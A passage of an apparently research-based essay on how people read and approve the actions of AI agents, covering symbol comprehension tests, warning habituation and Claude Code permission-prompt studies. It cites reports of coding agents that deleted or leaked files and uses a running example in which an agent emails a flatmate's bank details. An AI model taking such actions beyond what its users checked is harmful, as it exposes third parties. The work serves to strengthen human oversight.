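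One group saw a short description of the next action. A second also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third saw those details along with the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The last group saw the same facts as the third, arranged around a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice task, this group read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the approved auditor. The statement linked to the supporting log entries and left readers to judge whether this was a violation.

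| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People shown a short description approved unsafe requests in more than half of their decisions (66 of 120), compared with 29 of 120 for people shown the consequence statement. Most of that drop, from 66 to 39, came from giving people more information. The third screen added the user's instructions and the log together, so their separate effects are unknown. Reminding people of the user's own words may account for a good part of that drop, and would take up much less space than a log.

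The benefit of the consequence statement over the log is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% chance of containing the true effect under their model, runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference. The evidence that the statement saved time is somewhat stronger. It saved an estimated 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

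People also refused harmless requests slightly more often as the screens became fuller. They approved 110 of 120 with the short description and 103 with the consequence statement.

The consequence statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. These numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain a chain that runs through several files. If so, consequence statements also leave out information that matters, though less than symbols do.

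Several limits affect how far the results apply to real agents. The volunteers were unpaid and judged requests in invented scenarios. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, which would have meant publicly committing to it before collecting the data. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people reason to stay alert, whereas Ana might approve dozens of harmless emails before she sees a bad one. The statements on the screen were correct, but in a separate test, the monitor that would have to supply them missed or could not decide on 13 of 120 violations.

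The study did not test icons either. The short description is the closest of the four conditions to an action signal, but a set of symbols could do better or worse. The results show only that people missed many violations when they saw little about the action and fewer when they saw more.

The best of the four screens would have helped Ana only partly. It is designed to compare an action with what the user allowed, and Ana did ask the agent to send this spreadsheet to her landlord. Ben's details were in the file before the agent started work, so the agent's record of its steps would not show where they came from. Ana would have needed to be told what was in the file and whose information it was.

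### The cost of reading more

At the speeds measured in the study, a person would spend about 14 minutes on 50 approval prompts with short descriptions, 28 minutes with consequence statements and 32 minutes with full logs. Volunteers also rated the consequence statements and full logs as much more demanding than the short descriptions. Few people would accept half an hour of careful reading when using an agent that is meant to save them time.

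Evidence from older software suggests that many users would not read the screens at all. Balebako and colleagues cite research on Android phones in which only 17% of users paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. In the same research, only 3% of 308 users surveyed online fully understood the screen.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that could let them do so. Automatic approval was part of the cause in 80 of these reports. Some users turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the agent's command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports are not a random sample, so the numbers don't show how common either problem is.

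Those 31 reports also show that people can see the exact command an agent will run and still not learn what it will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" is short and precise, but the script could do anything. An agent can also produce a command so long that few people could interpret it.

A short notice can work if people see it. *Bolder Is Better* tested concise privacy notices in an experiment with 2,274 people. Some people could reach the notices only by clicking, while others saw them on a separate screen or as part of the screens they were already using. The notices raised awareness when they were prominent, especially when they described risky uses of data.

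Making a notice even shorter does not necessarily improve it. *How Short Is Too Short?*, a 2016 conference paper by Gluck, Schaub and colleagues, reports three online studies of privacy notices for fitness wearables. The researchers shortened the notices by removing the practices that a large majority of users already knew about, expecting people to take in more of what was left. In some cases people became less aware of the removed practices and no more aware of the rest. Describing the consequences in positive or negative terms had no effect.

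Measured in bits, "send" and "for user" are wasted on Ana. Gluck and colleagues' findings suggest that removing them to make "cannot undo" stand out might not make her pay any more attention to the words that remain. The notices they studied described a device's general practices, whereas an agent's prompts arrive repeatedly in the middle of a task, so cutting words could have a different effect. Replacing "send" with the landlord's name would keep the signal about as short and tell her something she needs to check.

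## Do people understand symbols they have not been taught?

People often misread an unfamiliar symbol unless words come with it. That is a problem for a code like the 21 symbols above, because many users would first see it in the middle of a task, and someone like Ben might see it only once. Makers of workplace signs have had the same problem for decades. They test a new symbol by showing it to people who have never learned it, asking what it means, and counting how many answers are right and how many are dangerously wrong.

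### How the test works

ANSI, the American standards institute, defines a safety symbol as an image that communicates a message without words, usually about a hazard or how to avoid it. The main American standard for these symbols is Z535.3. The shape around the image can show what kind of message it is. A yellow triangle means a hazard, a blue circle means an action to take, a red circle with a slash means an action to avoid, and a green square means a safe condition, such as an exit. People who know the shapes can get part of the message even if they don't recognise the picture.

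No standard safety-sign shape is an obvious fit for symbols that show what an AI agent is about to do. If the agent is about to send an email, a yellow triangle would usually exaggerate the danger, but a green square would wrongly suggest safety if the attachment contained someone's bank details.

A comprehension test usually goes like this:

1. Researchers write down in advance which answers count as correct and which misreadings would be dangerous.
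2. They recruit people who resemble the symbol's future audience and have had no training in it.
3. They show each person the symbol and where it would appear, but no caption.
4. They ask open-ended questions, such as "What do you think this means?" and "What would you do if you saw it?"
5. Judges score the answers separately, then settle their disagreements.
6. The researchers compare the totals with the pass marks.

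The questions are open-ended because someone who has no idea what a symbol means can still pick the most sensible answer from a list of four.

A critical confusion is an answer that reverses the meaning or would lead to harm in some other way. A well-known example comes from packs of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The symbol showed a pregnant woman inside a circle with a slash, to tell women not to take the drug during pregnancy. Some women thought it meant the pills were contraceptives. A woman who makes this mistake has no reason to ask a pharmacist, as she might if she couldn't work out the symbol.

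The pass marks usually quoted for Z535.3 are at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% critical confusions, in a sample of at least 50 people. The test procedure has changed over time, so designers should take the exact rules from the current text. Deppa and Martin (1997) describe one revision in *Human Factors behind the Improved ANSI Z535.3 Label Standard for Safety Symbols*. Clarion Safety, which sells safety signs, reports that the 2022 edition introduced new ways to test comprehension. The company expects the next revision in 2027.

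The international method, ISO 9186, also uses an open-ended question. Judges sort the answers into correct, wrong, opposite to the intended meaning, "don't know" and no response. The bodies that adopt a symbol, rather than ISO 9186 itself, decide what score is good enough. For international safety signs, people often quote a threshold of 67%, well below the American one.

Counting opposite answers separately is useful because the percentage of correct answers can be misleading. A symbol that 80% of people understand and 20% can't interpret may be safer than one that 85% understand and 15% take to mean the opposite.

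### Four good symbols can make a poor message

Safety standards mostly deal with one symbol at a time, but an action signal would put several in a row. Suppose each of the four symbols in SEND · MONEY · FOR USER · CANNOT UNDO just reaches 85% comprehension. If mistakes on different symbols are independent, the share of people who understand all four is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

Real mistakes probably aren't independent, because someone who struggles with one symbol is likely to struggle with the next. If the same 15% of people misread every symbol in a four-symbol message, 85% would still understand the whole message. If a different 15% misread each symbol, only 40% would understand all four. If mistakes were independent, 96% of people would have to understand each symbol for 85% to understand the whole message.

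The risk of critical confusion also grows with the number of symbols. If 5% of people dangerously misread each of the four symbols, and the mistakes are independent, about 19% would dangerously misread at least one.

A small test also gives only a rough estimate of how many people in the wider population understand a symbol. If 43 of 50 people answer correctly, the symbol scores 86% and passes. But the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 74% to 93%. A symbol that only 80% of the population understands would get 43 or more correct answers in nearly one in five such tests. The whole interval would lie above 85% only if at least 48 of the 50 people answered correctly.

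Critical confusions are harder to rule out because they are rarer. If 5% of the population misreads a symbol dangerously, the chance that a random sample of 50 people includes none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. So finding no critical confusions in a test of 50 people doesn't rule out a true rate of 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That would take at least 59 people, again with no critical confusions. Even a 5% rate may be too high for agents, since 50,000 of every million users would misread the symbol dangerously.

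### The dollar sign that meant "free"

A California privacy law led to some of the most detailed tests of digital symbols. The law lets people tell companies not to sell their personal information, and its draft rules allowed for a button or logo next to the opt-out link. For *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, Habib, Zou and colleagues (2021) developed 11 icons and tested icons and wording in four sets of online studies, with 520, 540, 1,468 and 421 people. Participants described in their own words what they saw and what they thought would happen if they clicked. Two researchers separately coded some of the answers, and once their agreement was high enough, one of them coded the rest.

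When people compared all the icons, 38.9% chose a dollar sign with a slash through it as the best symbol for "do not sell my personal information", more than chose any other. In a later round, other people saw a refined version alone, without words. Twelve thought it meant that something was free, six thought it meant that a shop didn't accept cash, and only one mentioned that selling was not allowed. Asking people to choose a symbol for a given meaning is evidently a poor test of whether they would understand the symbol by itself.

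Some people misread another icon even though it used a familiar road sign. It combined a dollar sign with a black-and-white "do not enter" sign, and they thought it meant losing money or having a low balance. The researchers suspect that people took the bar in the road sign for a minus.

The invented code for Ana's email could easily cause the same trouble. SEND · MONEY is supposed to mean that the agent will send financial data. If the second symbol were a banknote or a dollar sign, many people would probably think the agent was about to pay someone. Ana might press "allow" because she thought the agent was paying the rent.

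The most successful icon was a blue toggle switch with a tick and a cross. People could see that it involved a choice, but they needed words to know which choice. In the largest study, which used a mock website for a shoe shop, 93.4% of those who saw the toggle with the words "Privacy Options" expected it to lead to choices about their personal information. The words seem to explain most of this result, because they worked about as well without the toggle.

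After seeing early results, the California Attorney General's office proposed its own toggle, which was red and looked more like an iPhone switch. Habib and colleagues tested both designs, in red and in blue, next to the words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Of the 134 people who saw the official design, 38 (28.4%) thought it was a working switch already set to "do not sell", and that clicking it would let the company sell their data. People who believed this would avoid the link they needed to click to stop the sale.

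Ten of the 137 people (7.3%) who saw the researchers' own toggle made the same mistake. That is a large improvement but still above the 5% limit for safety symbols, although the sample is too small to show whether the true rate is above or below the limit. The Attorney General's office withdrew its version and later recommended the researchers' toggle in blue.

The share of people who understood the link depends on how strictly their answers are scored. With the better toggle, 21% wrote that clicking would lead to choices about the sale of their data, and another 5% expected information about the sale. A further 26% thought the click would stop the sale immediately, which the researchers counted as partly correct. Including those answers raises the total from about a quarter to about half. Neither figure is close to 85%, though that may be a harsh standard for a link that leads to a page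 with more explanation. It is a fairer standard for an approval prompt, because pressing "allow" makes the agent act.

The type of question mattered too. In the largest study, 40.0% of people who saw the toggle beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" rated it likely that clicking would give the website permission to sell their data. This idea had not stood out in their own descriptions, so the question may have suggested it to them.

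Cranor, Habib and colleagues (2020), in *CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing*, tested four more icons from the Attorney General's office and found no sign that they helped people understand. They showed 1,002 Californians the same link text, either alone or with one of the icons. With the text alone, 64% correctly expected information or choices about the sale of their data, compared with 56% to 59% when an icon was added. Each group had only about 200 people, so the drop could be chance. Two of the icons did make people more likely to remember the link.

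All these studies recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants were younger and better educated than the general population, so the public might well do worse.

### Icons for AI

The EU's optional icons only have to show that AI made or changed something, which is much easier than showing what an agent is about to do. Even so, two of the three use a word as well as the letters "AI". In its June code of practice, the European Commission (2026) describes user tests in several member states that measured whether people noticed and understood different designs, and how the designs affected trust and the impression of authenticity. People noticed all the designs, but versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity.

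PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports the Commission's broader statement that adding text improved performance on every measure. The wording in the annex to the code is more cautious, and the annex gives no scores or number of participants. The Commission has promised to publish the study's methods and findings, but they don't appear to be public yet. Until they are, outsiders can't judge whether the icons would meet a pass mark like ANSI's.

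People can misread a label even when it includes words. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) summarised existing research for the experts working on the EU's labels in *Understanding AI transparency*. They report that people often take "AI-generated" to mean that AI made the whole thing, even when a person wrote it and used AI for editing. A symbol without words can be even vaguer. Many products use a sparkle icon for AI, but Friedman points out in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* that it often marks a feature that uses AI rather than content that AI produced.

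Other designers have tried to show how an AI system works, which is closer to what an action signal must do, but their icons have had little testing. In *The process of gaining an AI Legibility mark*, Pilling, Akmal and colleagues (2020) describe icons for what data a system collects, where it processes the data and whether it keeps learning. Their paper is a design fiction. They invented the certifying organisation and its trials to explore what such a scheme might be like, so the paper contains no evidence on whether people understand the icons. They compare their abstract icons to laundry symbols, which they admit are not always easy to read.

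*The EASY-AI Symbology* (Ellis and Shimizu, 2024) presents symbols for the data, processes and models inside an AI system. People can combine these symbols into a diagram, or collapse part of a diagram into a simpler one. Ellis and Shimizu had not yet tested the symbols with users when they published them. Neither set of icons shows what an agent is about to do.

### Could people learn the symbols?

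Low scores at first sight would matter less if people learned the symbols quickly. Few people could have guessed that a gear means "settings" or that three arrows in a triangle mean "recycling", but both symbols are now widely understood. A set of 21 symbols is also small compared with what people learn to drive a car.

People may not understand a symbol even when it is widely used. The advertising industry introduced its AdChoices icon, a small triangle with an "i" in it, in 2010 to tell people that they could opt out of targeted advertising. Thousands of companies adopted it, and campaigns in the United States and Europe tried to explain it. Almost a decade later, Habib and colleagues showed it to 280 people. Only 40 remembered seeing it, and six expected it to lead to choices about advertising. More than half thought it offered more information about something.

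Users might learn symbols more easily from an agent, because they often see what happens next. If Ana allows a SEND symbol and then finds a message in her sent folder, she can connect the two. She would probably learn the common symbols within a few days, but Ben would get no practice. A symbol for "somebody else's data" is harder to learn this way because it may appear rarely, and Ana may see no effect on herself if she ignores it.

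People also need symbols to stay the same in order to learn them, which is unlikely while each toolmaker supplies its own icons. Habib and colleagues recommend introducing any new icon with words and testing again before removing the words, even once the icon is common. They also recommend public education to correct the specific misreadings that testing finds. For agents, that could mean a short explanation the first time a symbol appears, such as "This means information, not money, will leave your account."

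### Language, culture and disability

Wordless symbols were originally attractive because many workers couldn't read written warnings. ANSI recounts that in the early twentieth century, immigrants at the South Works steel mill had twice the accident rate of English-speaking workers.

An agent's signal appears on a particular person's screen, and the software is normally set to that person's language, so it can show Ana the words in English and the landlord the words in Polish. This weakens one of the main arguments for leaving words out, although people who have trouble reading in any language may still benefit from a picture.

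Understanding a symbol can also depend on language and culture. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Recap* of a 2021 symposium reports that Cranor said the California research showed that icons are often unclear and often depend on language and culture. A dollar sign is one example. Even the EU's "AI" label can need translation, and the code of practice lets publishers use the national-language abbreviation where local law rules out English. A symbol that tests well in one country would therefore need to be tested again in others.

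Blind users rely on the text that a screen reader speaks in place of an icon. If that text is just "envelope", they have to guess what the agent will do. "Send email to landlord" would work better for nearly everyone. The European Commission's code requires companies that sign it to make their AI labels work with screen readers and for people with colour vision deficiencies. It also mentions vibration alerts for people who can't hear a spoken label. A vibration can alert someone that a signal has appeared, but a single buzz can't convey the recipient, the data and whether the action is reversible.

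Habib and colleagues did not test their icons with screen readers. This is an important gap, because a symbol that 85% of people understand when they see it clearly could still be useless to someone who hears only a badly written description of it.

### A test for Ana's signal

A useful test would compare three versions of the signal for Ana's email: the four symbols alone, the same symbols with a word under each, and the plain sentence "Ben's bank details to landlord". Comparing the first two would show how much the words help. Comparing them with the third would show whether the symbols are worth having when software can write such a sentence.

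Half of the participants would take Ana's role and read that they had asked an assistant to email the household bills to their landlord. They would not be told that the file had a second sheet. The other half would take Ben's role, read that they had once given a flatmate their account number, and then see the signal on their own phone, although no current product would show it to them. Both groups should include older people, people reading in a second language, people with colour vision deficiencies and people who use screen readers. The test would need 1,200 participants, with 200 for each version in each role.

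Everyone would answer in their own words before seeing any suggested answers:

- What is the assistant about to do, and has it done it yet?
- What information will it send, and to whom?
- Whose information is it?
- What would you do now?
- Could anyone undo this afterwards?

Judges would score the message as a whole, because people need all its parts to make the decision. They would also need a list of critical confusions before they read any answers. It might look like this:

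| Misreading | Critical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It's paying my landlord" | Yes | Ana would judge a payment and overlook the disclosure |
| "It's only saving a draft" | Yes | She would expect another chance to check |
| "It has already gone" | Yes | She or Ben would see no point in trying to stop it |
| "'For user' means only I can see it" | Yes | She would think the file was private |
| "'Cannot undo' means nobody can alter the file" | Yes | A warning would sound like a security feature |
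| "It's sending a photo of the bills" | No | The format is wrong, but she would still know that information was leaving |
| "I don't know" | No | She might open the file or ask |

If the designer wants 95% confidence that the true rate of critical confusions is below 5%, no more than four people in a group of 200 can make one. The designer should also check the results separately for smaller groups, such as screen-reader users, and recruit more of them if there are too few to tell. The designer could then give half of the participants a one-minute explanation of the symbols and retest everyone a month later to see how much of the teaching lasted.

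The most revealing question would probably be "Whose information is it?" The four-symbol version does not show whose it is, so participants in Ana's role should say they can't tell. Anyone who confidently answers "mine" has made a critical confusion, even if they read all four symbols correctly.

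## Do people notice the signal, and do they go on noticing it?

People taking a comprehension test concentrate on the symbol, but Ana's agent shows her its signal while she is thinking about her heating bills. The signal also looks much like the last thirty she was shown, and she might press "allow" without taking it in. She may not look at it at all. She may be habituated, meaning that her attention to the signal has weakened because she has seen it so often. Or she may have decided that such signals are hardly ever worth reading.

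All three end in the same click, but they leave different traces and call for different remedies.

| Why Ana misses the signal | What researchers would expect to see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| She never looks at it | Her eyes don't land on it, even the first time | Putting it where she is already looking |
| She is habituated | Her response weakens with repetition and recovers after a break or a change of appearance | Varying it, or showing it less often |
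| She has decided it isn't worth reading | She pays more attention to warnings that are usually right, and a new colour makes little difference | Fewer false alarms |

### People who never look

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an early eye-tracking experiment in which Whalen and Inkpen asked 16 people to browse the web normally. None of them looked at the browser's lock icon. People could easily miss an action signal too if it appears in a corner while the agent keeps working.

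People are less likely to miss a screen they have to pass through, but they can still overlook what is on it. Android phones used to list an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or location, just before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) asked 25 people to say what they were thinking while they installed a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions to them. Once people had gone past the list, the researchers asked what had been on that page.

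Four of the 24 people they counted (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and the other ten didn't know the list existed. With so few people, the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but in the team's larger online survey, a similar 17.5% said they had looked.

Better wording would not have helped the ten who had never noticed the list. Two of them knew they were accepting some kind of agreement but thought it was legal terms. Of the ten who knew about the list, three volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location until she found that a great many did. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time, so she may have become habituated or drawn a reasonable conclusion, and it is hard to tell which from an interview.

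### What repetition does to attention

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. The usual explanation for this habituation is that the brain forms a model of what it has seen and responds less to anything that matches. People don't choose to do this and may not know it is happening.

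*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation over five days. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 40 different warnings, each four times a day for three seconds, and rated how serious each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in appearance. The researchers also showed pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day, to separate habituation from fatigue, because tired people would respond less to the new pictures too.

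People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. The drop was smaller for the warnings that changed.

Someone can glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and correctly refuse, so looking less doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on people's own phones. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers forbade four permissions: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these before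 starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At first they refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

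In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of refusing (refusals per installation) by about 2.7% if the design was fixed and 1.2% if it changed. Each student saw about 71 warnings, so a refusal rate that started at 87% would fall to roughly 50% with the fixed design and 74% with the changing one, close to what the researchers observed.

Students may also have stopped believing the warnings because nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. This may explain some of the decline, but it is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the groups. Installing a forbidden app had no bad consequences in either group, and a new colour or animation doesn't show whether an app is dangerous, so changing the design should have made little difference if disbelief were the only cause. When the experiment ended, students still rated their concern about the forbidden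 permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

People can even be habituated to a warning they have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of twelve versions, which differed in features such as politeness and button wording. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. Polite requests and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to consent. The researchers measured how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

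*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this carry-over in an online experiment. People who had repeatedly seen an ordinary notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and fatigue did not explain it. A later paper with the same title (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, and adds that the carry-over may occur even in people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification. Years of cookie banners and update notices may therefore have partly habituated Ana to her agent's signal before she first sees it.

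### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 hides something harmful, and Ana takes 16 seconds to read each one, the median for short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' study. She would read for about four and a half hours per harmful request. If she recognised 45% of them, as people in that study did, she would need about ten hours of reading to catch one. That could be worthwhile if the request would empty her bank account, but not if it would send her shopping list to a colleague. Ben would also weigh this differently, because he bears the harm while Ana does the reading.

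Akhawe and Felt found signs of this kind of judgement in a much larger dataset. They recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013. Warnings about malicious software or phishing, where a fake site tries to steal passwords, were almost always right. SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, were often false alarms caused by a badly configured server.

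| Warning | Clicked past it in Firefox | Clicked past it in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified site (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back when the warnings were reliable, so people don't ignore every warning. Their response also depended on the SSL problem. In Chrome, users clicked past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. This may be because an expired certificate surprises people on a site that used to work.

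The difference between the two browsers is harder to interpret. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Someone who turns back from one suspicious site but visits a second one nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and click past one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she would see ten and click past nine, a rate of 90%, although she did the same thing. Akhawe and Felt also suspect that the extra warnings made Chrome's users pay less attention to each one.

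Some decisions to ignore a warning look reasoned but are probably mistaken. In Firefox, Linux users clicked past 18.2% of malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. This makes some sense, because little malware targets Linux. But Linux users also clicked past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, and Linux doesn't protect someone who types a password into a fake site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take risks.

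### One dangerous command among many

The largest published test of approval prompts for agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the programming agent tested, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

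A better test is to plant a request that everyone should refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

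Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the planted command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

Repetition during the session can't be the main problem, because roughly 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought habits from other software, not understood what the command would do, or assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. People behave differently when something of their own is at stake. In an older experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of participants clicked past a security warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those who logged in with their own details.

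The refusal rate in Anthropic's study was also far below the 45% for short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half of the requests were unsafe. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command. The people and tasks differed too, but the gap fits the idea that people are worse at spotting a problem when problems are rare.

The experiment didn't compare different labels or layouts, so it can't show whether a better signal would have helped. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because its agent can work for longer with fewer interruptions, and the company published the figures to explain why it was removing most of the prompts. In a response also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks, but readily accepts that "confirmation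 fatigue is real".

Users push back much more when Claude Code shows them a plan, and they reject 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully because plans appear less often and concern the work they care about. But rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the figure doesn't measure attention alone.

People describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 reached the questions on permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

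These were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so their answers can't be compared directly with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers. The answers are more useful for explaining why attention drops. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests, which sounds like habituation. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. A third, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing.

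People also seem to pay attention selectively. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Ana's email probably wouldn't get this extra scrutiny, because she asked for it and it deletes nothing.

### How well do the remedies work?

Changing a warning's appearance has the best evidence behind it. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) found that changing warnings held attention better than fixed ones in a scanner study of 25 people. They found a similar result in a test with 80 people on their own computers, using mouse movements as a stand-in for attention. Of the twelve variations they tried, the four that worked best were adding a pictorial symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle and making it zoom in.

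In the three-week phone experiment, refusals fell by 11 percentage points when the design kept changing, compared with 32 when it stayed the same. This is a large effect, and it persisted even though all the students who saw the changing design noticed the changes. But the researchers had to supply four new designs every four days, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted three months. The students were also looking for four forbidden items they had memorised. Ana has no such list, and a label that reads "SEND · MONEY" doesn't include Ben's name, even if it jiggles.

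Another approach is to force attention onto the detail that matters, which users can easily miss when the rest of the message is familiar. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. An agent's user has to notice the same kind of change if one word in the fortieth signal differs from the previous thirty-nine.

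In a 2007 laboratory study, also covered in that summary, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón randomly moved the buttons of a security warning so that people couldn't click from memory. People ignored the warning less often in risky situations, but the study didn't follow them over time.

Requiring more clicks appears to do little to stop people from bypassing a warning. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often.

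Designers also need to emphasise the right detail. Android displayed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". When Felt and colleagues asked what the permission allowed, 35.3% of people chose making calls and 31.8% chose charging purchases to their credit card. The researchers suspect that people relied on the heading and paid less attention to the smaller text. An agent that displayed SEND in large letters and the recipient in small ones could cause a similar mistake.

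The simplest remedy is to interrupt people less. In a 2014 experiment that Vance and colleagues also summarise, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog at four different rates. When it appeared more often, the share of people who immediately recognised a change fell to about a third. The test was short and online, so it doesn't show how long the benefit of fewer dialogs would last.

Breaks between warnings also helped in the phone experiment, where the odds of a student refusing a forbidden permission roughly doubled after at least a day without a warning. The evidence is weaker than for changing the design, because the result is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a break can't make things worse. Ana's agent could send several emails an hour, so even if her attention recovered overnight, that would not protect her by the afternoon.

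If designers don't reduce the interruptions, users may do it themselves, often bluntly. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for typed commands. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

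The drawback of showing fewer signals is that the agent does more without telling anyone. This approach works well only if the software can pick out the actions that deserve attention. For Ana's email, it would have to recognise Ben's bank details as a reason to interrupt her. If it didn't, she would see no signal.

### Easy to learn, easy to ignore

A standard symbol is easier to learn because it stays the same, even across different companies' agents, but this also speeds up habituation. If every agent uses the same symbols, a person who has dismissed hundreds of them at work may hardly notice even the first one that a different agent shows at home.

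Designers could keep a symbol's meaning fixed while changing what surrounds it. The phone experiment did something similar, keeping the wording of the forbidden permissions while changing the colours and animations. But it used plain words, so nobody had to learn a symbol. Someone still learning that an envelope means "send" might mistake a red envelope for a different command.

A more promising design would keep routine signals small and uniform and make a few serious ones look different. *The Fog of Warnings* supports this. In its experiments, less habituation carried over from everyday notifications to warnings when the warnings looked different or called for a different response. Ana might see a plain line for most emails, but have to choose between "remove Ben's details" and "send them anyway" for this one.

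The special treatment would have to stay rare. If an agent used it for every tool that counts as destructive under MCP's defaults, people would soon get used to it, just as they have to everything else.

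## Can a signal help affected people who are not the agent's user?

Ben has no screen showing him the agent's signals, no "allow" button and no agreement with the company that makes Ana's agent. A signal on Ana's phone helps him only if she acts on it in his interest. If the agent also sent Ben a message before emailing the landlord, saying "Ana's assistant is about to send your bank details to her landlord," he would know what was coming, but what he could do about it would depend on more than the message's wording.

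| What Ben might do | What he needs besides the signal | Does it still help after the email has gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A way to reach Ana or pause the agent, and enough time | Only to prevent a repeat |
| Withhold the data | To hear about the agent before he shares anything | Only for data he has not yet shared |
| Leave | Another way to settle bills with his flatmate | Partly |
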